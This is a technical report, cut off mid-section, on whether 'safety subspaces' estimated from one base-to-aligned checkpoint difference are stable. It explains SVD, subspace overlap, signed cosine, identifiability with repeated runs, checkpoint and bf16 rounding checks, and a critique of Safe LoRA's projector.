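# How stable are safety-relevant weight subspaces estimated from a single checkpoint difference

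## Weight differences, singular vectors and angles between subspaces

A safety subspace is a small set of directions in a language model's weights that, on some accounts, contains the effect of safety training. Researchers usually look for it by subtracting the model's weights before safety training from its weights after, then keeping the strongest directions in the difference. Some then try to protect those directions during later training. They normally use a single pair of models, although the developer could have repeated the training with another random seed and obtained a slightly different result. Whether the strongest directions would have been the same is partly a question of linear algebra, and stating it precisely requires a few tools.

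### From two checkpoints to one matrix

A language model does most of its computing with weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns turns a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, into a list of $m$ numbers, $Wx$. The small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers with seven such matrices in each. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and three are in the feed-forward part, which processes each position by itself. Their sizes include 896 by 896, 128 by 896 and 4,864 by 896. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment of training.

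A base model has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Alignment fine-tuning continues from there on far less data. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and often afterwards on pairs of answers of which one is marked as better. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, describe the aim as better responses together with the refusal of harmful prompts. Every training step nudges the weights a little. For one matrix, the sum of all the nudges is the checkpoint difference

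$$D = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

For the same input $x$, the aligned matrix returns $W_{\text{base}}x + Dx$, so $Dx$ is what fine-tuning added to that matrix's output. In a running model, fine-tuning also changes the input by altering earlier layers, which $D$ for one matrix does not capture. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found updates of about 1 to 13 percent of the size of the base weights across seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

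Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) helped establish the practice of subtracting checkpoints in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They called the difference across the whole model a task vector and showed that task vectors can be added and subtracted to change a model's behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same length left the share at 4.8 percent. At least in this case, then, the difference's effect on behaviour depends on its direction as well as its length. The arithmetic requires two models with the same architecture, and in all of these experiments they also had the same pre-trained starting point.

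A task vector records the change in every weight but doesn't separate the strong parts of that change from the weak ones.

### Input directions and output directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes that separation, one matrix at a time. It writes $D$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$D = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top, \qquad r = \min(m,n).$$

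The numbers $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are the singular values. Each $u_i$ is a left singular vector, a list of $m$ numbers with length one, and each $v_i$ is a right singular vector, a list of $n$ numbers with length one. The $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_i$. What the pieces do becomes clear when $D$ acts on an input:

$$Dx = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i^\top x)\, u_i.$$

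In the first piece, the product $v_1^\top x$ measures how much of the input $x$ lies along $v_1$. The piece multiplies this by the strength $\sigma_1$ and adds that amount of $u_1$ to the output. The right singular vectors are therefore the input directions the change responds to, and the left singular vectors are the output directions it adds.

The input and output sides of a weight change can behave very differently. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing $W$ and training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product (times a constant) is the change. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares LoRA runs that had the same training objective but different random seeds. The agreement between two runs was 0.99 for the top output directions but only 0.07 for the top input directions. The input directions differ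 because $A$ starts from random numbers, which carry over into the input side of the update. Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights has no random $A$, so there is no reason to expect the same asymmetry there. A subspace comparison is hard to interpret if it doesn't specify which side it uses, and papers are not always clear about this. In defining their alignment subspace, Ponkshe and colleagues write "right singular vectors" in the text but use $U$, the left ones, in the formula.

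### The top-k subspace

The first $k$ left singular vectors form the columns of an $m \times k$ matrix $U$. The top-$k$ subspace consists of all sums of multiples of these columns. The first $k$ right singular vectors define a second top-$k$ subspace, on the input side, in the same way.

The columns themselves are a poor description of the subspace. A tabletop has many pairs of perpendicular arrows lying in it, all equally good, and if one turns the pair the tabletop stays where it was. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, call this rotational ambiguity. It means that subtracting one $U$ from another can give a large answer even when the two subspaces coincide. The remedy is the projector

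$$P = UU^\top,$$

an $m$-by-$m$ matrix which stays the same however one turns the columns. Applied to a vector, $P$ keeps the part inside the subspace and discards the rest; $I - P$, with $I$ the identity matrix, does the reverse. Ponkshe and colleagues use the pair in just this way on later fine-tuning updates, keeping the component inside a candidate safety subspace in some experiments and removing it in others.

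The energy of a matrix $D$ is the sum of its squared entries, the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert D \rVert_F^2$, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2$. Projecting $D$ onto its top-$k$ subspace keeps a share $(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2)/\lVert D \rVert_F^2$ of its energy, and no other $k$-dimensional subspace keeps more. Projecting another update $X$ onto the same subspace keeps a share $\lVert PX \rVert_F^2 / \lVert X \rVert_F^2$ of the energy of $X$. If $D$ has singular values 3, 2 and 1, its energy is 14, and its top direction holds 9/14 of it, or 64 percent.

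### Principal angles and overlap

Two $k$-dimensional subspaces have $k$ angles between them, called the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen. In practice this search is unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues define the cosines of $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ as the singular values of the small $k$-by-$k$ matrix $U_A^\top U_B$.

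The overlap condenses the $k$ angles into one number, the average squared cosine:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert U_A^\top U_B \rVert_F^2}{k} = \frac{\cos^2\theta_1 + \dots + \cos^2\theta_k}{k}.$$

The measure is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *LoRA* (2021), Edward Hu and colleagues applied a measure of this form to the input side of fine-tuning updates, comparing two runs with different seeds and, as a reference, two random matrices. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, and Altaf use the same formula on the output side. Ponkshe and colleagues allow the two subspaces to have different dimensions and divide by the smaller one.

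A small case shows what the number does. In ordinary three-dimensional space let plane A be the floor, with basis vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Let plane B contain the first of these and tilt up from the floor by 60 degrees, so that its second basis vector is $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Multiplying out,

$$U_A^\top U_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal angles have cosines 1 and ½, so they are 0 and 60 degrees. The two planes share a line, and their directions perpendicular to that line are 60 degrees apart. The overlap, which is the mean squared cosine, is $(1 + \tfrac14)/2 = 0.625$.

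That is less overlap than chance would give, though it sounds substantial. Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share at least a line, so their overlap is never below 1/2, and for two random planes it averages 2/3. In general, random $k$-dimensional subspaces of an $m$-dimensional space overlap by $k/m$ on average. This is because a random unit vector has an average squared component of $1/m$ along any given axis, and therefore $k/m$ inside a given $k$-dimensional subspace. Averaging over the $k$ basis vectors of the other subspace doesn't change this value.

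At the size of a real weight matrix, the random baseline is close to zero. With $k = 16$ and $m = 896$, the matrix $U_A^\top U_B$ has 256 entries whose squares average 1/896. The squares sum to about 0.286, and dividing by 16 gives an overlap of about 0.018. The standard deviation for two random subspaces of this size is only about 0.0015, so an overlap of 0.03 on one such matrix would be far outside chance. The typical angle between the two subspaces would still be 80 degrees, so an overlap above the random baseline is not enough to show that the subspace is stable.

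An intermediate overlap can arise in more than one way. An overlap of 0.25, fourteen times the baseline, could mean that four of the sixteen directions coincide and the other twelve are perpendicular, or that all sixteen have tilted by 60 degrees. Only the first case leaves a usable core of four directions, so the list of angles is worth printing next to the average. The list is also useful when the overlap is high, because the overlap is still 0.94 when fifteen directions coincide and one is lost entirely.

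The baseline also depends on the shape of the matrix, which matters when a study reports one average for a whole model. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf reports a random value of 0.04, about twice the 0.018 above, because two of the seven matrices in each layer have only 128 rows and therefore a baseline of 16/128, or 0.125. Averaging $16/m$ equally over the seven shapes gives 0.044 (this report's own calculation, for the output side). Kim and colleagues weight each matrix by the size of its update rather than equally, so their averages are not directly comparable with Altaf's.

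### What overlap leaves out

Overlap measures only how closely the subspaces of two updates align. If one run changes the weights by $D$ and another by $-D$, the second update cancels the first, yet both have the same singular vectors up to sign, the same projector, and an overlap of 1. The singular values determine which $k$ directions are kept, but overlap weights those directions equally. Because it uses only the left or only the right singular vectors, it also doesn't capture which input direction is paired with which output direction.

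The signed cosine keeps all of this. It treats each update as one long list of numbers and takes the ordinary cosine between the lists:

$$\cos(D_A, D_B) = \frac{\langle D_A, D_B\rangle}{\lVert D_A\rVert_F \,\lVert D_B\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle D_A, D_B\rangle$ multiplies the entries pairwise and adds them up. Substituting the two decompositions shows the difference from overlap:

$$\langle D_A, D_B\rangle = \sum_{i,j} \sigma_i^A \sigma_j^B \,(u_i^{A\top} u_j^B)(v_i^{A\top} v_j^B).$$

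A pair of pieces contributes only if both its output directions and its input directions agree. The contribution is signed and proportional to both strengths. The table compares an update $D_A = 3u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top$ with four others that have the same top-2 input and output subspaces.

| Second update | Change from $D_A$ | Overlap, $k=2$ | Signed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top$ | none | 1 | 1 |
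| $u_1v_1^\top + 3u_2v_2^\top$ | strengths exchanged | 1 | 0.6 |
| $3u_1v_2^\top + u_2v_1^\top$ | inputs paired with other outputs | 1 | 0 |
| $-3u_1v_1^\top - u_2v_2^\top$ | sign reversed | 1 | −1 |

The formula also accounts for the LoRA runs with different seeds. For the top piece of each update alone, multiplying the output agreement of 0.99 by the input agreement of 0.07 gives a signed cosine of about 0.07 (this report's calculation). *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* reports 0.07 for whole updates at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest.

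Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that pushes a model towards the better answer in each pair, and found different results depending on the measure. A control run used the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of them, which left no net preference to learn. Overlap barely distinguished the control from a real run: the first real run scored 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with a second real run that used another seed and data sample. The signed cosine was 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control, which is typical of two random 896-by-896 matrices. The control shared all its training pairs with the first real run but only 16 percent with the second, which complicates the comparison, and Altaf does not treat the gap as a clean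 measure of the preference signal.

Signed cosine and subspace overlap are not interchangeable. Two updates can have a signed cosine near zero and still share many output directions, and a method that projects onto a subspace depends on those directions but not on their signs.

### One pair of checkpoints is one draw

Both measures need two differences, but someone who downloads a base model and its aligned version has only one. That $D$ depends on the random seed, which set the order of the training examples, and on which examples the developer sampled. Repeating the full training run from the same base model with a new seed and sample would give a different $D$, with different singular vectors and a different top-$k$ subspace. The SVD returns $k$ directions for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers, and gives no margin of error for them. In *LoRA*, Hu and colleagues suspected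 that the directions of an update beyond the top few may contain mostly noise accumulated during training. Someone with a single released pair has to work out which of the $k$ directions would reappear if the developer repeated the training.

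## What the subspace is meant to estimate, and what one difference can identify

To say which directions would reappear, one first has to define what repeated runs have in common. Write the checkpoint difference of each run as

$$D = S + N.$$

The common update $S$ is the average of $D$ over all runs of the same training recipe from the same base model. The run-specific variation $N$ is the remainder, so it averages to zero, but it can still be large and have strong directions of its own. When researchers compute a subspace from one released pair, they are estimating some property of $S$, usually its top-$k$ subspace, and $N$ is the source of error.

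### What counts as another run of the same recipe

The average depends on what may change between runs, and studies that repeat their training vary different things. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) keeps the corpus, settings and number of steps fixed, so a new seed changes only the random initialization of LoRA's matrix $A$ and the order of the data. Even then, benchmark scores varied between runs by roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) draws a new corpus for each of five runs from one pool of generated documents. It treats the spread as evidence about resampling the data, not about other models, optimizer seeds or recipes. Altaf changed the seed and the data sample together.

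| What changes between runs | What $S$ contains | What "stable" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and data order | The reliable effect of this exact dataset | Retraining on the same files gives the same subspace |
| Also the sample, from the same source | The reliable effect of the source | A fresh sample gives the same subspace |
| Also the source | What datasets of this kind have in common | Another developer's data gives the same subspace |
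| Also the objective | What several training methods have in common | Another method gives the same subspace |

Each step down the table tends to move energy from $S$ to $N$. For example, a quirk of one dataset appears in every rerun on that dataset, so it is part of $S$ in the first row, but it is part of $N$ in the second row because a fresh sample would remove it. A claim that a subspace is stable therefore needs to specify which row it refers to.

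Some claims about stability don't fit in the table. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ask for "convergent identifiability", meaning that a safety region should come out the same whichever safety dataset is used to find it. For three of the four methods they tested, the model stays fixed and only the prompts for locating the region change, so a region could pass that test and still fail to reappear in a retrained model.

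### One matrix, two unknown parts

Suppose that $D$ is a two-by-two matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, or $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ for short. Its top direction is the first axis. At least two recipes could have produced it:

- In recipe A, every run puts 3 on the first axis, and chance decides whether the second axis gets $+1$ or $-1$. Then $S = \mathrm{diag}(3,0)$, and in this run $N = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$.
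- In recipe B, every run puts 1 on the second axis, and chance decides whether the first axis gets $+3$ or $-3$. Then $S = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, and in this run $N = \mathrm{diag}(3,0)$.

Both recipes produce this $D$ in half of their runs, so $D$ gives no evidence for one recipe over the other. Yet the top direction of $D$ is the top direction of $S$ under recipe A and is perpendicular to the top direction of $S$ under recipe B. More generally, any $S$ is consistent with $D$, including $S = 0$, because one can always set $N = D - S$.

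Statisticians face the same problem when they try to split a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part (one with few nonzero entries). A matrix with a single nonzero entry is both low-rank and sparse, so it could belong to either part. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) and *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (2010) both assume that the low-rank part is not sparse and the sparse part is not low-rank, because the sum does not determine the two parts without such restrictions.

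The usual restriction for a checkpoint difference is to assume that the entries of $N$ are independent noise of equal size. In a large matrix, such noise spreads thinly over all directions, so a very large singular value has to come from $S$. The assumption rules out cases like recipe B, where $N$ is concentrated in one direction. The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption that does not come from $D$.

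### What a second run adds

Now suppose there are two independent runs, $D_1 = S + N_1$ and $D_2 = S + N_2$. Multiplying one by the transpose of the other gives

$$D_1 D_2^\top = SS^\top + S N_2^\top + N_1 S^\top + N_1 N_2^\top.$$

Since $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent and average to zero, so do the last three terms. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over runs,

$$\mathbb{E}[D_1 D_2^\top] = SS^\top.$$

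The matrix $SS^\top$ has the same column space as $S$. This space, which consists of the output directions in the common update, is now identifiable without any assumption about the shape of $N$. The product $D_1^\top D_2$ identifies the input directions in the same way.

Under recipe A the product is $\mathrm{diag}(9, \pm 1)$, which averages to $\mathrm{diag}(9,0)$. Under recipe B it is $\mathrm{diag}(\pm 9, 1)$, which averages to $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. A single pair can still mislead, because under recipe B the two runs are identical half the time. Identifiable means only that enough runs would determine the answer. With many runs one could also average the differences, since their mean is $S$, but the product is correct on average even with two runs.

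Neuroscientists use the same method when they show an animal or a person the same image several times. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes it for recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025) show in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* that averaging is not enough when repeats are few. When they simulated responses with no signal and averaged four repeats, the average still contained the noise correlations. Correlating independent repeats with each other removes this bias.

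A second run also makes weaker signals detectable, though the gain may be modest. *Better Together* (Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, 2025) studies two noisy datasets that share one hidden signal. In its simplified model, with equally strong signals and as many variables as samples in each dataset, the signal's variance must be at least twice the noise variance for the signal to be detectable in either dataset alone. Joining the datasets lowers this threshold to about 1.7 times (this report's calculation from the paper's formulas).

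All of this requires independent runs. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, analyse two noisy copies of one unknown matrix and find that noise shared by both copies acts as part of that matrix. Shared training data has the same effect on fine-tuning runs. Runs on identical files estimate the $S$ in the table's first row, regardless of the number of seeds.

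Bun and colleagues also take the directions found in one copy and measure their strength in the other, which gives an unbiased estimate of their strength in the common matrix. In this report's adaptation to checkpoint differences, one takes the singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ from the first run and computes $u_i^\top D_2 v_i$. Over many second runs, this averages to $u_i^\top S v_i$, the strength of that pair of directions in the common update. The first run's own singular value tends to be too high because the SVD selects directions that make it large.

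### How much of a difference repeats

The inner product from the signed cosine, $\langle D_1, D_2\rangle$, averages to the energy of $S$. If two independent runs are about equally large, their cosine therefore estimates the share of a run's energy that belongs to the common update:

$$\cos(D_1, D_2) \approx \frac{\lVert S\rVert_F^2}{\lVert S\rVert_F^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert N\rVert_F^2}.$$

For Altaf's two DPO runs, the share would be about 8 percent. For supervised fine-tuning, it would be about 19 percent on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 42 percent on another small model, SmolLM2-360M. These figures are this report's calculation, which treats an average over matrices as if it were one matrix. They are probably a little high for a fresh sample, because the paired runs shared some training examples. Most of the energy in these differences would then be run-specific, except perhaps on SmolLM2-360M, where the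 split is closer to even. The top directions could still be reliable, because $S$ can determine the top of the spectrum if it concentrates its 8 percent in a few directions while $N$ spreads over hundreds.

Runs can behave similarly even when $S$ is small. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned image models with three seeds and found cosines of 0.14 to 0.24 between the weight updates, but the resulting changes in how strongly images matched text prompts had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), LoRA updates from different seeds had a cosine of 0.026, mostly because $A$ was initialized randomly, yet the resulting changes in the model's predictions correlated at 0.93. So $N$ is noise only in the sense that its weight changes don't repeat across runs. A released model contains both $S$ and its own $N$, and a direction that wouldn't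 reappear in another run may still affect how that model behaves.

### The cut at k needs a gap in the common update

Knowing the column space of $S$ is not enough to determine its top-$k$ subspace. Take $S = \mathrm{diag}(3,2,2)$. The top-1 subspace is the first axis, and the top-3 subspace is the whole space. The top-2 subspace contains the first axis and one direction from the plane of the other two. Every direction in that plane is equally strong, so more runs cannot determine which one belongs. The top-$k$ subspace is identifiable only if the $k$-th singular value of $S$ is strictly larger than the next. This condition also fails when $k$ exceeds the rank of $S$. For example, if $S$ has rank four and we keep sixteen directions, the other twelve are arbitrary.

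Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause similar problems. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, argue that with 1,000 samples, two neighbouring eigenvalues of a covariance matrix should be treated as equal if they differ by less than 21 percent. These eigenvalues correspond to squared singular values, so the equivalent threshold for singular values is roughly 10 percent. The figure applies to their statistical model and not directly to weight matrices.

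The gap has to be in $S$, and a gap in $D$ does not guarantee one there. For example, $D = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ has a clear gap, but it could also be the sum of $S = \mathrm{diag}(2,2)$, which has no gap, and $N = \mathrm{diag}(1,-1)$.

### The common update and the commonly used directions

People who compare top-$k$ subspaces between runs often take high overlap as evidence about $S$. Strictly, the overlap concerns another object. The left singular vectors of $D$ are the eigenvectors of $DD^\top$, and its average over runs is

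$$\mathbb{E}[DD^\top] = SS^\top + \mathbb{E}[NN^\top].$$

The second term does not cancel, because each run's variation is multiplied by itself. In both toy recipes, $DD^\top$ equals $\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$ in every run, so the top-1 subspaces of any two runs have an overlap of 1. Under recipe B, the direction they share is absent from $S$.

The subspace could estimate either of two targets. One is the column space of $S$, or its top-$k$ part, which describes the change that the recipe reliably makes. The other is the top eigenspace of $\mathbb{E}[DD^\top]$, which describes the output directions along which the recipe makes large changes, even if the sign of those changes or the inputs they respond to vary between runs. The LoRA runs that shared their top output directions but hardly any of their top input directions are close to the extreme case in which the input direction is completely random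 in every run. In that case, $S$ would be zero even though the output direction was perfectly stable.

The second target can be the right one, for example when a method blocks all later changes along certain output directions. But overlap between runs is weak evidence that they learn the same thing, because fine-tuning runs on unrelated data also overlap well above chance, with signed cosines near zero. Altaf attributes this to directions that fine-tuning uses in general. Kay and colleagues found something similar in brain scans, where about 12 principal components of the noise were highly reproducible between halves of the data, compared with about 4 of the signal.

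Combining only the subspaces from several runs does not remove the distinction. Yang and Ma (2025), in *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE*, analyse a method that finds the top subspace of each matrix, averages the projectors and keeps the strongest directions of the average. It can isolate the shared directions only if the individual parts of the matrices don't all contain a common direction, and in recipe B they do. When noise is strong, the method's error also does not shrink to zero as the number of matrices grows, because the SVD of each noisy matrix is biased and averaging does not remove the bias. To estimate $S$, it is therefore safer to average the differences before computing the SVD.

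### Why more runs cannot isolate safety

Even if someone ran the recipe a thousand times and knew $S$ almost exactly, its top subspace may have nothing to do with safety. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but also to be helpful, to answer in a certain format and to predict a new kind of text. Every run teaches all of these, so all of them are in $S$. If $S = \mathrm{diag}(3,2)$, with answer format on the first axis and refusal on the second, the top-1 subspace is perfectly stable but contains only answer format.

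Altaf measured a property that is stable but not specific, the stable rank of an update (its energy divided by its squared largest singular value). On Qwen2.5-0.5B, as a fraction of the maximum possible rank, it was 0.097 after training on instructions and 0.093 after training on Wikipedia articles, a difference that could be zero given the spread across layers. Repeating a run changed it by at most 0.0014. Li and colleagues found that a set of neurons can be fairly stable across safety datasets largely because it includes neurons that also matter for harmless requests. For one method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 62 percent of the neurons selected with any of the ten datasets were selected with all ten. This fell to 16 percent when neurons that the same method selected for harmless requests were removed.

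Splitting $S$ into safety and everything else poses the same problem as splitting $D$ into $S$ and $N$, because a sum does not determine its parts. Repeated runs could separate $S$ from $N$ because $N$ changes from run to run, but they cannot split $S$, since both of its parts repeat. A matched control can separate them. This is a fine-tune with the same model, optimizer and amount of training but without the safety content. If the control's common update is $\mathrm{diag}(3,0)$, subtracting it from $S$ leaves $\mathrm{diag}(0,2)$, the refusal direction. The subtraction assumes that removing the safety examples leaves the rest of the learning unchanged. If the model also learns the answer format differently without them, part of that difference will end up in the supposed safety direction.

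## Computing the difference and choosing how many directions to keep

When subtracting one checkpoint from another, it is easy to choose the wrong base model or to analyse a difference that is mostly rounding error. The result has singular vectors even in these cases. After ruling out both mistakes, one still has to choose how many directions to keep, and this choice usually affects the subspace more than the formula for the projector does.

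### Checking that the base model is the right one

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, appears to have been trained from the last checkpoint of the third of three mid-training runs, which the institute published only as a side branch. The cosine between the two checkpoints' weights is 0.995. To study SFT, most people would instead subtract the main released base model, but Altaf found that its cosine with the SFT checkpoint is 0.00 across all 112 matrices, so the two models don't share a random initialization. Altaf has not confirmed the cause of this mismatch with the developers.

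The difference between two unrelated models has a stable rank 0.077 times the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the correct difference and 0.336 for a random matrix. The first two are similar because trained weight matrices already have a few strong directions, and subtracting an unrelated matrix doesn't remove them. A researcher could therefore extract a "safety subspace" from two unrelated models without seeing anything suspicious in the spectrum.

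A high cosine is evidence that the base checkpoint is the right one, but not proof. All seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in Altaf's study had a cosine of at least 0.99, but the OLMo SFT checkpoint also reaches 0.991 with the other two mid-training runs, which are siblings of its parent. For two matrices of equal norm, the energy of the difference is proportional to one minus the cosine, so subtracting a sibling would give a difference with about 1.8 times the correct energy. If the mid-training part is perpendicular to the fine-tuning part, nearly half of that energy would come from mid-training (this report's calculation). A low cosine doesn't prove that the base is wrong either, because models trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics have cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their true base.

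When checkpoints from several training stages are available, one also has to choose which two to subtract. In OLMo 2 1B, SFT changed the weights by 9.8 percent of their size, while the later DPO and reinforcement learning stages changed them by 0.4 and 0.3 percent. The DPO update therefore has roughly 0.2 percent of the energy (squared size) of the SFT update (this report's calculation). If DPO taught the model something important about safety, the top directions of the full difference between the base and final models could easily miss it. Subtracting the checkpoint before DPO from the one after it would isolate the DPO update, but updates this small are subject to the problem described next.

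### Checking that rounding did not erase the update

Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size, and is about 0.00012 around 0.02, a typical size for a weight. If fine-tuning moves such a weight by less than half a gap, the rounded value usually stays the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the smallest visible change is roughly 1/256 of the weight's size.

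How much this matters depends on how the developer trained the model. If the training software keeps the weights themselves in bf16, it discards every small step, so they never add up. Altaf's first runs kept the weights in bf16, and 77 to 98 percent of them never changed. The later runs kept the weights in 32-bit precision (fp32), and at most one in 100,000 stayed the same.

Many developers keep an fp32 copy of the weights during training and round it only to run or save the model. Small steps accumulate in the copy, but a bf16 weight changes only when their sum crosses a rounding boundary. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) calls this weight sticking and attributes slower reinforcement learning in bf16 to it. In *AuroraRL* (2026), only 1.27 percent of the parameters that changed in fp32 in a single step still differed after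 rounding. Far more weights change over a whole training run, but *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning consistently leaves more bf16 weights unchanged than SFT does.

The simplest check is to count the entries of $D$ that are exactly zero, where both checkpoints store the same weight value. Altaf found that 1.5 to 3.1 percent of entries were zero for most released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The share was 14 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 39 percent for OLMo 2's DPO stage and 52 percent for its reinforcement learning stage.

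As a second check, Altaf simulates rounding error to estimate which directions could come from it. Every weight gets a random error of up to half a gap, drawn independently for each checkpoint. The largest singular value of the resulting error matrix is the rounding floor. By Weyl's inequality, rounding alone cannot produce a singular value above this floor.

| Released update | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the rounding floor |
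|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 2.1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 14.0% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 38.8% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 3% |

The simulation probably exaggerates the error for small updates. If a weight barely moves, both checkpoints round it the same way and the errors cancel, which produces the exact zeros. The difference could still be usable even in the last row, because the matrices of OLMo 2 1B have 2,048 directions each, and 3 percent of that is about 60 (this report's calculation). A subspace of six directions could lie well above the floor, but most of the directions in a subspace of a thousand would be ones that rounding could have produced.

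Rounding can also undo an edit when the corrected model is saved. Altaf scaled one update down very slightly, and storing the result in bf16 erased 88 percent of the intended change.

### Safe LoRA and the projector that does nothing

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed an early and influential way to use the difference. They start with an aligned model that someone has fine-tuned with LoRA, possibly on harmful data. The aim is to keep what the model learned while restoring its refusals. For each layer that LoRA changed, with update $X$, the method works as follows:

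1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get $D$.
2. Build the projector onto the column space of $D$, $\hat{P} = D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top$.
3. Compute the cosine between $X$ and $\hat{P}X$.
4. If the cosine is below a chosen threshold, replace $X$ with $\hat{P}X$. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

The idea is that updates outside the column space of $D$ are more likely to damage safety. The trouble is that for a square matrix of full rank, nothing lies outside. Such a matrix has an inverse, so $(D^\top D)^{-1} = D^{-1}(D^\top)^{-1}$, and therefore

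$$\hat{P} = D\,D^{-1}(D^\top)^{-1}D^\top = I.$$

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Hsu and colleagues' main test model, the matrices they correct are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. Altaf notes that real fine-tuning updates have full rank in the strict sense. If $D$ is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole output space, so projecting onto them changes nothing and $\hat{P}X = X$. The cosine in step 3 is then always 1, and the method never corrects a layer.

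The argument has two exceptions. The first is a matrix with more rows than columns, because its columns cannot span the whole output space. A 4,864 by 896 matrix, for example, gives a projector onto 896 of 4,864 dimensions. The second is a difference produced by LoRA training. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), a LoRA safety update has exactly as many non-negligible singular values as the LoRA rank. The projector then covers only part of the output space, but its dimension is the rank chosen before training.

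Hsu and colleagues' results for the exact projector are hard to reconcile with the algebra. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness score from 1.06 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Applying the exact projector lowered the score to 1.18, whereas multiplying by the identity would have left it at 4.66. Numerical error is one possible explanation, because computing $D^\top D$ squares the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which can make the inverse very inaccurate in ordinary precision.

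In practice Safe LoRA uses a different matrix, which Hsu and colleagues introduce as a faster approximation:

$$C = \frac{DD^\top}{\lVert D\rVert_F} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lVert D\rVert_F}\,u_iu_i^\top.$$

$C$ takes about 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 for the exact projector. However, $C$ multiplies each direction by a different factor, whereas a projector either keeps or removes each direction. The factor for direction $i$ is its share of the energy of $D$ times the norm $\lVert D \rVert_F$. For $D = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, the exact projector is $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, the projector onto the top direction is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, and $C$ is about $\mathrm{diag}(2.85, 0.32)$. Stronger directions get larger factors, but the factors also depend on the size of $D$, so doubling the alignment update would double every factor.

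For a real model the factors are probably tiny. Suppose the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix are about 0.02 in size and alignment changed the matrix by 6 percent. Then $\lVert D\rVert_F$ is about 5. If the top direction holds 4 percent of the energy, $C$ multiplies it by 0.2, and the average factor over all directions is about 0.001 (this report's calculation, with assumed sizes). Multiplying an update by $C$ would then remove almost all of it. This fits the results on the 100 harmful examples, for which Hsu and colleagues corrected every LoRA layer. The corrected model was almost the same as the original. Its harmfulness score was 1.055, compared with 1.058 for the original, and its quality score was 6.34, compared with 6.31. Both had an attack success rate of 3.03 percent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from shrinking the harmful update, whatever its directions.

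### CSULoRA and its two-sided version

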